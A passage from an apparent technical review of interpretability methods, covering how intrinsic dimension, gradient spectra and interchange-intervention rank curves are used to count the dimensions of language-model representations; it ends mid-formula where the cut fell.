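Suppose an activation's five nearest neighbours are at distances 2.0, 2.4, 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0. The logarithms of 3.0 divided by each of the first four are 0.405, 0.223, 0.105 and 0.034. Their average is 0.192, and its reciprocal, 5.2, is the estimated dimension. Levina and Bickel show that dividing the sum of the logarithms by k − 2 instead of k − 1, where k is the number of neighbours, removes the bias in large samples. This lowers the estimate here to 3.9. They also give the estimate's variance as about m²/(k − 3), where m is the true dimension. With five neighbours the standard deviation is 71% of m, so an estimate from one activation is very imprecise. They average the estimates over all points and over every k from 10 to 20.

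TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, chose the smallest possible neighbourhood so that curvature and changes in density would matter as little as possible. For each activation they take the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of the second distance to the first. By the argument above, μ exceeds a value t with probability t⁻ᵐ. They sort the ratios and plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the share of ratios up to μ. The points should fall on a line through the origin with slope m. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give a closed formula for n activations:

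m̂ = (n − 1) / Σᵢ ln μᵢ.

For five activations with ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.80, the logarithms add up to 1.21 and the estimate is 4/1.21, or 3.3.

### Duplicates, noise and sample size

If the third activation had a near-duplicate 100 times closer than its second neighbour, its ratio would be 100 instead of 1.20, and the estimate would fall from 3.3 to 0.7. An exact duplicate makes r₁ zero and the ratio undefined. Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% of the ratios, which protects against a few such cases. On simulated 20-dimensional data with extreme outliers, discarding them raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

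Trimming does not help when the prompts form large groups. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, took activations of Qwen3-8B at the last word of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Nouns had a clearly higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. But the passages ended in more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. A preposition's 128 neighbours could therefore all be the same preposition in other contexts, while a noun's had to include other nouns. When both classes had 25 words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension.

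They derived that the switch happens when the neighbourhood size k reaches N/w, because if N activations divide evenly among w words, neighbourhoods must start to include other words at that size. The estimates changed at this point in all eight models they tested, and also with the Levina–Bickel estimator. Prompts for interchange experiments often reuse a few templates and values, so an estimate from them may describe the variation within one template.

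Noise usually raises the estimate. Facco and colleagues simulated a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN correctly estimated 2 dimensions from about 1,000 points, but its estimate rose with many more points because the nearest neighbours were then close enough for the noise to affect their distances. Small variations in wording or punctuation can have the same effect in a transformer.

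Denti and colleagues address this with GRIDE, which compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 100th and 200th. They tested it on 5,000 noisy points along a spiral, whose true dimension is 1.

| Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.99 |
| 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

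The confidence interval for TwoNN ran from 2.91 to 3.08, so an interval can be narrow even when the scale is wrong. The usual remedy is to try several scales and look for a range where the estimate stays level. Very large neighbourhoods are also a problem because they include the curvature of the whole set.

Estimating high dimensions also takes many points. Because the number of neighbours within distance r grows as rᵐ, halving the typical distance to a neighbour takes 2ᵐ times as many points, or four times as many for a sheet and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. With too few points, the nearest neighbours are far away, the density is no longer constant across the ball, and the estimate tends to be too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that this shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension. Many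 papers therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, although noise can raise them. Hubs, which are points near the centre of the data that count as near neighbours of many others, can also raise an estimate. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) reports this for embedding tables, which hold the fixed vector a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

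### One coordinate, many directions

Suppose a model stores an angle φ as the point (cos φ, sin φ) on a circle. The angle is one number, and a point's close neighbours lie along a short arc, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the circle's linear span is a plane, and its variance is equal in two directions.

Adding the coordinates cos kφ and sin kφ for k = 2 to 10 leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1, because the angle still determines every coordinate. But over a full turn, the 20 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one half, so the participation ratio is 20 and no linear subspace with fewer dimensions contains the curve. Chun and colleagues point out that a local estimator such as TwoNN cannot measure this global dimension.

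When the prompts differ only in the variable, the dimension of the linear span is an upper bound on the sufficient rank. Every difference h_s − h_b then lies within the span, so copying the span has the same effect as copying the whole activation. The sufficient rank is therefore at most 2 for the circle and at most 20 for the bending curve. For the bending curve it can be much lower than 20, because later layers might use only cos φ and sin φ, in which case copying those two coordinates would be enough.

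Intrinsic dimension can give a lower bound on k, the dimension of the subspace. For a given base, the edited activation depends on the source only through the k numbers Pᵀh_s. If the variable can change continuously in m independent ways and the output must reproduce it exactly, the rest of the network has to recover m independent quantities from those k numbers. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz function, one that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, cannot raise the dimension of a set, so k must be at least m if the remaining layers are Lipschitz. The bound may still be too low. A continuous map from a circle to a line always gives two different angles the same coordinate, so a circle needs two dimensions even though its intrinsic dimension is one.

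When prompts vary only a continuous variable and the output reproduces it exactly, the sufficient rank therefore lies between the intrinsic dimension and the dimension of the linear span. Most experiments do not meet these conditions. The four-value model from the first section has four isolated activations, so their intrinsic dimension is 0, but the model's sufficient rank is 2. If sentence length also varies, the activations lie on four parallel lines. With a few hundred prompts, an activation's nearest neighbours are on its own line, so TwoNN gives about 1, which reflects only sentence length.

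Activations pooled over ordinary prompts vary in topic, syntax and other ways, which can raise the estimate without changing the sufficient rank, as the truthfulness study by Cho and colleagues illustrates. Unless this variation is controlled, the intrinsic dimension is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the sufficient rank. Holding everything but the variable of interest constant would remove the variation, but it may leave too few activations for an estimate. For example, a variable with ten values in one fixed template gives only ten points.

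### Estimates from language models

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimated intrinsic dimension in six models with between 768 and 2,048 dimensions. It used activations from every token position in passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or about 1,800 per layer. The estimates rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell.

| Model | d | TwoNN, peak | Levina–Bickel, peak | Levina–Bickel, final layer |
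|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks stay between about 19 and 22 while the width of the models nearly triples. This may be a real regularity, but the models share the same text source and small sample size, which could pull high estimates towards a common value. On the same activations, the Levina–Bickel peaks are 20% to 39% higher. Mabrok attributes this gap to a known bias of that estimator in finite samples.

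Larger models give numbers of a similar order. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied GRIDE to five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions. It used last-token representations of 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed web corpus, in batches of 10,000. Intrinsic dimension was in the tens. Its main peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 in four of the models and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

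The profile depends on where within a layer the dimension is measured. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, applied all three estimators to the last token of multiple-choice questions in 28 models. They found a clear hump in the outputs of the MLPs (the feed-forward part of each layer), but a more gradual change in the residual stream. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports the rise and fall with TwoNN at two model scales, and in an 8-billion-parameter model it was already visible early in training.

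The rise is not universal. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers of Qwen3 models solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They estimated it from one activation per generated token, using a version of the Levina–Bickel estimator.

### What a peak in the middle layers may mean

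Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage where a model first forms an abstract representation of its input. Shuffling the words of the corpora kept the dimension low throughout, and untrained models had no peak. Around the peak, classifiers became worse at recovering sentence length and individual words, but reached about their best accuracy on syntax and meaning. Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. This correlation is weak evidence because it covers only five models on three corpora. The shuffling and training results are stronger evidence that the peak does not come from the architecture alone.

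They do not show that abstraction requires more dimensions. Zhang and colleagues also locate abstraction in the middle layers, but cite a *fall* in intrinsic dimension as evidence. Their data differ from Cheng and colleagues' in several ways, including the use of successive tokens from the same solutions, so the two profiles need not contradict each other. But if intrinsic dimension can either rise or fall with abstraction, we cannot identify abstraction from the shape of the profile.

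Schulte and Rügamer doubt that these profiles measure intrinsic dimension. They argue that layers consist of Lipschitz operations, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. This argument has a gap when the activations come from a single token position, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The dimension at the last token could therefore rise even if the dimension of all positions together could not. Their other argument avoids this gap. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero at every layer. A positive estimate therefore describes how the activations are spaced at some scale.

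Schulte and Rügamer then traced the rise to the distances, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios move towards 1. For example, if two distances grow from 1.0 and 1.2 to 3.0 and 3.2, the inverse logarithm of their ratio rises from 5.5 to 15.5, whereas multiplying both distances by three would leave it unchanged. The entropy of the variance spectrum, the kind of quantity used to define effective rank, rose and fell over the layers in a very similar way. They suggest that the profile mostly reflects how evenly variance spreads over linear directions.

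Even if that is true across layers, it doesn't make the two kinds of measure interchangeable. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) found that in language models' representations of compositional data, nonlinear intrinsic dimension reflected meaning, while linear dimension reflected superficial aspects of the text.

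Osman and colleagues found the central peak at different scales, both when neighbourhoods contained a single word and when they contained many. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only where neighbourhoods were switching from one word to several, and they conclude that it is an artefact. Cheng and colleagues also saw a smaller late peak in their models but did not analyse it further.

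Interventions would test more directly whether the central peak matters for computation. Zhang and colleagues found that removing selected components from the middle layers reduced accuracy more than removing others, which shows that those components matter but doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Cheng and colleagues propose limiting the dimension of individual layers while a model processes text, but leave that experiment to future work.

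## Counting the directions that change the output

Variance and neighbour distances depend only on the activations, so a direction that has no effect on the output can count as much as one that does. Gradients measure this effect. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is a vector of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the output changes with one coordinate of the activation. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the output almost unchanged.

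A researcher can count the directions for one variable by combining the gradient with the difference between the source and base activations, or count those for a whole layer by combining gradients with each other over many texts.

### The effect of copying a subspace

Tanyel and Ayvaz derive the count for one variable. They measure the output by z, the log odds of the source input's answer over the base input's answer. z is the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores a model uses to compute its next-token probabilities.

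For one pair, let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the activations, and let w be the gradient of z at the midpoint between h_b and h_s. Adding a small vector v to the base activation changes z by about wᵀv. A subspace interchange adds PPᵀΔ, so its effect is about wᵀPPᵀΔ. For a single direction d this becomes

(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ).

The factor dᵀΔ is how far the edit moves the activation along d, and wᵀd is how sensitive the output is to that movement. If either factor is zero, copying the direction has no effect.

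The average over pairs is dᵀE[wΔᵀ]d. Transposing the matrix in the middle doesn't change this number, so only its symmetric part matters:

M = sym E[wΔᵀ] = ½ (E[wΔᵀ] + E[Δwᵀ]).

The mean effect of a rank-k interchange is then tr(PᵀMP), where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Whole-state patching copies every direction, so its mean effect is tr M. If we split the activation into orthogonal parts, the mean effects of copying each part add up to tr M.

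Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the eigenvalues of M. By a theorem of Ky Fan, no subspace with k dimensions can have a mean effect above

λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_k,

and the k leading eigenvectors reach this bound. The eigenvalues therefore form a spectrum of effects. Each one is the average change in log odds from copying its eigenvector's direction, and computing them requires no trained subspace.

In the four-value model, suppose that the logit of each value is the inner product of its vector with the activation. The nearest value then has the highest logit. In the plane that holds the values, the gradient w equals Δ. If sentence length is unrelated to the value, averaging over the 12 swaps gives

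M = [4/3 0 0; 0 4/3 0; 0 0 0],

with sentence length as the third coordinate. The eigenvalues are 1.33, 1.33 and 0. One direction gives at most half of the whole-state effect of 2.67, and two give all of it. The third eigenvalue stays at zero however much sentence length varies, whereas the same coordinate misled every variance count.

Even in this example, directions with the same mean effect can have different IIA scores. Every direction in the plane has a mean effect of 1.33, but some succeed on more swaps than others.

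### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances, so they can't be negative. Those of M can. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two coordinates, where Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Changing the input moves only the first coordinate, but the output depends equally on both. The matrix is

M = [1 ½; ½ 0],

with eigenvalues (1 ± √2)/2, or 1.207 and −0.207. The leading eigenvector points halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5° to the first axis.

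| Part copied | Movement of the activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvector | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Other eigenvector | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1.000 |

Copying the leading eigenvector moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although changing the input doesn't move it. The output also depends on this coordinate, so copying the leading eigenvector changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. Copying the other eigenvector undoes the movement and lowers the output. The variable lies exactly along the first axis, so the leading eigenvector's larger effect doesn't make it a better description of the variable.

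For any single pair, at most two eigenvalues of M differ from zero:

½ (wᵀΔ ± ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖).

One eigenvalue is positive and the other negative unless w and Δ are parallel. In the example from the first section where whole-state patching has no effect, w = (0, 1) and the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero.

Negative eigenvalues also change the shape of a rank curve, which plots the best attainable effect against k. Suppose an activation has seven dimensions and M has the eigenvalues below.

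| Rank k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue λ_k | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Best mean effect | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The curve rises while the eigenvalues are positive, stays level where they are zero and then falls to the whole-state effect of 1.0. A cumulative-variance curve can never fall. At a threshold of 95% of the whole-state effect, the count is two, but those two dimensions produce 130% of the effect, partly because they leave out the directions that would move the output back. A low count can therefore mean that a few directions are enough to push the output past the threshold, even if the model's own effect involves more.

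### When all pairs share one readout direction

The spectrum is especially simple at the readout, the last block's output at the last token position. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding, the matrix that turns an activation into logits, come after it. If every pair contrasts the same two answers, such as "great" and "terrible", the gradient w is the difference between those two tokens' unembedding vectors, apart from a small effect of the normalisation. Swapping base and source reverses the signs of both w and Δ, so wΔᵀ stays the same.

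Each pair's gradient is then a multiple cᵢ of one vector w̄. With m = E[cΔ], the average of wΔᵀ is w̄mᵀ, the same form as for a single pair. Unless w̄ and m point the same way, M has one positive eigenvalue, one negative eigenvalue and d − 2 zeros.

The best attainable effect is therefore λ₁ at rank one, and it stays there through rank d − 1 because the added eigenvalues are zero. At rank d, including the negative eigenvalue lowers it to tr M. If the two-dimensional example had eight more coordinates that neither varied nor affected the output, the best effect would be 1.207 at ranks one through nine and 1 at rank ten.

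The gap depends only on the angle θ between w̄ and m:

λ₁ / tr M = ½ (1 + 1 / cos θ).

The ratio is 1.21 at 45° and 3.38 at 80°. Subspaces trained with the usual objective often exceed whole-state patching, so this gap matters in practice.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the result in thirteen models on tasks with two answers, searching for the subspace with the largest effect at ranks 2 to 64. In the median task, the largest effect they found was 1.000 to 1.007 times the largest effect of a single direction, depending on the model. This flat curve is strong evidence for the theory, but weak evidence that the model stores the variable in one dimension. The curve would be flat even if the activations differed between pairs in fifty directions, because the score depends on only one contrast between answers.

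When a task has more than two possible answers, the gradients can point in different directions. Suppose one pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1). Then M has two eigenvalues of ½, so a single direction produces at most half of the whole-state effect, and two directions produce all of it. A task with twenty possible names also needs more than one direction.

### Where the approximation fails

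All of this neglects the curvature of the output. With H for the matrix of second derivatives at the midpoint, an edit v has an additional effect of

½ vᵀH(v − Δ),

plus smaller terms. The additional effect is zero when v = Δ, so the approximation is better for whole-state patching than for a subspace. At the readout, the curvature errors for subspaces also cancel on average if the test set contains every pair in both orders.

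Attribution patching is a common shortcut that multiplies Δ by the gradient at the base activation to estimate tr M. It approximates the effect of patching the whole activation, so it doesn't show what effect patching a subspace can have.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that tr M was close to the measured whole-state effect at the readout, with a median error between 0.05% and 3.8% depending on the model. In 41,286 tests across several ranks k, no trained subspace had an effect significantly above the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which limits its logits to between −30 and 30. In that model, the effect of the best single direction exceeded λ₁ in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after they removed the limit.

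Inside the network, the bound often fails. In six small models, a trained direction had a larger effect than λ₁ at 4,894 of 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed 85% of the effect at those places. An attention weight near zero barely changes when its score changes slightly, so the gradient there is small, but a larger change in the score can still raise the weight a great deal. These measurements cover only rank one, so they don't test the sum of several eigenvalues.

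The number of pairs also matters. In most tasks with more than two answers, the bound computed on the test pairs rose from rank 1 to rank 16 by a median of 0.36 to 1.74 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. When the leading eigenvectors came from the training pairs instead, the effect on the test pairs changed by only −0.02 to 0.05 over the same ranks. Much of the extra spectrum was therefore specific to the test pairs. A count of positive eigenvalues should use one set of pairs to find the eigenvectors and another to measure their effects.

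### Sensitivity of a whole layer

The matrix M requires a causal variable and pairs of inputs that differ in it. To describe a whole layer without choosing a variable, one can use the Jacobian J(x), the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every coordinate of the activation on input x. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, average the product of the Jacobian with itself over a set of texts,

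Σ = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)],

and define the layer's causal dimensionality κ as the effective rank of Σ. For a unit direction v, the number vᵀΣv is the average squared change in the logits per unit step along v, to first order. The eigenvalues of Σ can't be negative, so effects in opposite directions don't cancel as they can in M.

The idea of counting the directions that change the output comes from the study of functions with many inputs. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) averages the outer product of a function's gradient with itself and uses the resulting matrix to find the directions along which the function varies most. If the function has the form h(aᵀx), this matrix has rank one and its leading eigenvector points along a. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) notes that an eigenvalue is zero only if the function is constant along its eigenvector, and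 recommends choosing the subspace's dimension at the largest gap between eigenvalues.

Some functions have no such gap. For the squared length of a vector, ‖x‖², the eigenvalues are all equal when the inputs are spread evenly in every direction. The gradient has a single direction at each point, but that direction changes between points, so the average includes every direction. A language model could likewise be sensitive to ten directions on each text and to thousands over a large collection. The effective rank of Σ doesn't distinguish this model from one that is sensitive to thousands of directions on every text.

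The order of averaging also matters. If a step along v raises a logit by 1 in half of the texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average Jacobian is zero along v, but the average of JᵀJ along v is 1. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the singular values of an average Jacobian can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. They illustrate this in four open language models and prove that a direction selected from the average Jacobian can explain arbitrarily little or much of the activation variance.

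### An estimate of 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions

Sarkar and Deka used 200 prompts of general text and report κ ≈ 1,990 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. This would mean the output is sensitive to about 86% of the dimensions. But they did not compute the eigenvalues of Σ, which would have taken thousands of backward passes per prompt.

They instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. They multiplied each feature's activity by the gradient of a loss that measures how much the model's prediction changes, then averaged the absolute value over prompts to get a score. They counted the features whose score exceeded a fixed cutoff, and did this for dictionaries of seven sizes.

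| Features in the dictionary | Features above the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

The figure of 1,990 is the plateau, κ, of the curve κ(1 − e^(−m/τ)), where m is the dictionary size, fitted to the counts for the four largest dictionaries. The counts themselves show no plateau, since doubling the dictionary from 524,288 to 1,048,576 features raised the count by 87%. The bootstrap interval for κ runs from 545 to 5,130, and the upper end is more than twice the number of dimensions in the full space.

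Sarkar and Deka call 1,990 an order-of-magnitude figure and put more weight on the ratio κ/d, which was 0.77 or 0.86 depending on the curve they fitted. But this ratio is the same estimate divided by 2,304, so it is no more certain. The bootstrap interval corresponds to ratios from 0.24 to 2.23.

The number of features can also exceed the number of dimensions, because several features can share one direction. The count reached 28,801 with another set of dictionaries, in which the number of active features was not held constant across sizes. This doesn't contradict the limit of 2,304, because the limit applies to the rank of Σ. For the same reason, a count of 1,427 features doesn't establish that the rank is 1,427.

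Their own controls support this objection. The attribution scores are informative, since they agree fairly well with exact patching (a rank correlation of 0.84 over 1,000 features). But in a toy model with 50 known causal directions in a 64-dimensional space, none of 24 trained autoencoders recovered any of them. Replacing the trained encoder of the smallest Gemma dictionary with a random one raised the count from 328 to 3,040, although the language model was unchanged.

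They also report a participation ratio near 280 that stayed level across dictionary sizes. They computed it from the features' attribution scores instead of the eigenvalues of Σ, so 280 and 1,990 are not low and high estimates from the same spectrum. The ratio measures how unevenly the scores are spread over the dictionary, and they treat it as a heuristic.

Sarkar and Deka count 328 features for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B because they set each model's cutoff at the 98th percentile of the scores in a dictionary of 16,384 features. Two per cent of 16,384 is 328, so any model, or any layer with its own cutoff, would give the same number. They acknowledge this and make a better comparison by applying the larger model's cutoff to the smaller model, which gives 336 features. This suggests that the two models have similar distributions of scores near the cutoff, but it doesn't show that the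 number of causal dimensions is independent of model size. They also tested the larger model with only one dictionary.

### A much lower count from exact Jacobians

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for each layer and multiplied them together. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer's Jacobian and 6.7 for the product across all 32 layers. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the product across all layers fell from about 326 at random initialisation to about 42 at the end of pretraining, so training accounts for much of the reduction.

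These numbers don't directly contradict the estimate for Gemma-2-2B, because the models, starting layers and outputs differ. Fernando and Guitchounts measured changes in the final residual-stream activation instead of the logits. They also passed one token at a time through each layer, which leaves out attention to earlier tokens, and kept at most 512 singular directions when they multiplied the layers. Still, the estimates are so far apart that "the Jacobian's effective rank" means little without these details.

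When the effective rank is 6.7, more than seven directions can still affect the output. Suppose the eigenvalues of Σ are 98, 1 and 1. The effective rank is 1.1, but a variable that requires both weak directions has a sufficient rank of two. A weak direction can determine the answer when the leading candidates are nearly tied.

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested this at the final activation of ten models. Xu changed the activation along the 5% of directions to which the logits respond least, and compared the results with random changes of the same length. The logits moved less than they did under the random changes, as expected, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average.

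This happens because a squared change in the logits weights every token equally, even though only a few tokens are plausible in a given context. In Xu's example, "cup" and "glass" are equally likely. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a squared logit change of 2ε² and a prediction change of about ε²/2. The same edit to two implausible tokens gives the same squared logit change but almost no prediction change. The objection applies to the definition of κ, which uses the logits. Sarkar and Deka's attribution scores measure changes in the prediction, and so does M if z compares the two answers of interest.

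### One variable among many

A layer's total includes every direction that affects any logit on any of the texts. Most of these directions may be unrelated to the variable under study. If the four-value model had 38 more coordinates that influenced other tokens equally strongly, the effective rank of Σ would rise from 2 to 40, but the four values would still need only two dimensions.

*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark built from linguistic tasks, makes the corresponding argument for a variable with two values. If such a variable affects the output, information about it must be present at some token in every layer's residual stream, and one direction there should be enough to change it. The argument establishes that the information is present, but it assumes that the model stores it in a single direction. One direction per variable is still compatible with a total of 1,990 for the layer.

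The total can provide an upper bound on one variable's rank only if it counts every direction that has any effect. Copying all of those directions would then give the same output as copying the whole activation. An effective rank gives little weight to weak directions, so it provides no such bound. Very few eigenvalues are exactly zero in real activations, so the strict bound may be close to d and of little use.

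## Raising the rank of an interchange intervention step by step

The gradient calculation predicts the effect of copying a subspace, but its bound often does not hold inside the network. A direct test trains subspaces of increasing rank, copies each one, and records how often the model's output changes as predicted. Each rank requires a separate search, so this takes far more compute than calculating a spectrum.

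### One search for each rank

Before training, the researcher chooses a causal variable, a site (a layer and token position) and a set of base and source pairs, and works out which output the variable predicts for each pair. DAS then looks for the best subspace at a fixed value of k. In each training step, the model runs on the source input, the edit copies the part of h_s inside the current subspace into the base run, and the model completes that run. Gradient descent adjusts P to lower the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the predicted output. The columns of P must stay orthogonal and of length 1, so implementations either construct P to guarantee this or penalize departures from it.

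The score has to be measured on pairs that the search hasn't used. A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) free parameters. In Qwen2.5-3B, where d = 2,048, that is 2,047 for one direction and 32,512 for sixteen. Steele and colleagues trained their subspaces on roughly 160 to 240 items, so a subspace could fit many chance patterns in the training pairs.

The researcher repeats the search at several ranks k, plots the held-out IIA against k, and reports the smallest k whose score is within a stated tolerance of the score for whole-state patching. If whole-state patching scores 0.90 and the tolerance is 5% of that score, the cutoff is 0.855. The spacing of the ranks limits the precision of the answer. Steele and colleagues tested ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so if four is the smallest tested rank that meets the cutoff, the smallest sufficient rank could be three or four.

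Gradient descent can also get stuck, so it helps to train several subspaces at each rank from different random seeds. A rank is sufficient if at least one subspace of that rank reaches the threshold, so it is legitimate to use the best seed, as long as the test pairs aren't used to choose it. The same applies to choosing the site. The carry-digit study, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, screened four layers and two token positions, compared three seeds on 256 tuning pairs, and fixed the choice before scoring 64 other pairs.

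### Where the curve starts and ends

At k = 0 the edit changes nothing, so the IIA is the share of pairs for which the base run already gives the predicted output. This share is zero if the prediction always differs from the base answer, but it can be around one half for yes-or-no tasks, where many swaps leave the correct answer unchanged. At k = d every choice of P gives the same score as whole-state patching. Both scores can be computed without training, and a rank curve is hard to interpret without them.

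Even with random subspaces, the effect of the intervention rises from zero at rank 0 to that of whole-state patching at rank d. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace contains a share k/d of the squared length of h_s − h_b. A trained subspace should therefore be judged by how many fewer dimensions it needs than random subspaces do to match whole-state patching, since matching it with most of the dimensions is unremarkable.

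Accuracy isn't always highest at the largest rank. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, on a task where it should say yes only if an amount lies between two prices. One proposed variable is whether the amount is above the lower price. Suppose the base input has prices of $2.50 and $7.50 and an amount of $1.50, while the source input has prices of $3.50 and $8.50 and an amount of $9.50. The correct answer to both is no. But if only the comparison with the lower price comes from the source, the amount passes both tests and the predicted answer is yes.

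Patching the whole state at a site that holds both comparisons would also copy the source's failed comparison with the upper price. The model would then answer no and the pair would count as a failure, so the threshold needs a different reference here. Wu and colleagues used the model's task accuracy, which was 85%. Task accuracy isn't a strict ceiling either, since an edit can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Their best IIA for the lower-price variable was 90%.

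A high score at k = 0 also makes a raw threshold too lenient. One remedy is to measure progress from the floor to the ceiling:

adjusted score = (IIA at rank k − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.90, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.80 is 89% of the ceiling but only 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

### Plateaus, steady rises and falls

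If the curve reaches the whole-state score and then stays level, the additional directions make no difference that IIA can detect on the test pairs. But IIA can level off before the effect on the output does, because each pair only passes or fails. In the four-value model, copying one direction moved the activation from east to (−0.14, −0.20). This counted as a successful swap to south because south's logit of 0.20 exceeded west's 0.14. Copying both coordinates would have given south a logit of 1. Log odds would show that difference, so they are worth plotting alongside the IIA. At the readout, a curve can also be flat from rank one just because every pair contrasts the same two answers, as the previous section explained.

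A plateau well below the whole-state score is harder to interpret. The curve must eventually reach that score at full rank, so the missing effect may be spread over many directions that each add very little, or the search may have failed at the higher ranks. More training pairs or more seeds can help distinguish these explanations.

If the score rises steadily with rank and never plateaus, different input pairs may depend on different directions. Poorly trained subspaces can produce the same curve, because larger subspaces copy more of the source activation whatever their orientation. If the score rises at the same rate for random subspaces, the trained curve provides almost no evidence about where the variable is.

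Published curves of IIA against rank often fall after a peak, but the best attainable IIA can't fall at low ranks. If we extend the best rank-k subspace with a direction orthogonal to it and to every difference h_s − h_b in the test set, the rank rises by one and the edited activations stay the same. With n test pairs and d-dimensional activations, such a direction always exists while k + n < d. For 64 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the best attainable IIA therefore can't fall before rank 4,032.

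A drop in the score between ranks 4 and 32 must then come from the search. If the score on the training pairs stays high, the larger subspace has overfitted them. If the training score drops too, the optimiser has missed a solution, and starting the larger search from the smaller subspace may fix the problem. Close to k = d, no harmless directions are left to add, so the intervention must also copy other variables and any directions with negative eigenvalues, which push the output back towards the base answer.

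### Learning the size with a mask

Testing every rank is impractical in a large model. Wu and colleagues needed about an hour and a half for one search at one site in Alpaca, so trying all 4,096 ranks at that speed would take about 256 days. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns the rank and the directions in the same run.

It trains a full rotation R, which gives the activation d new coordinates in a fixed order. A mask then determines how much of each coordinate comes from the source:

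edited activation = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh_b + m ∘ Rh_s],

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For a variable that occupies the coordinates from a to b, the mask at coordinate i is

mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β),

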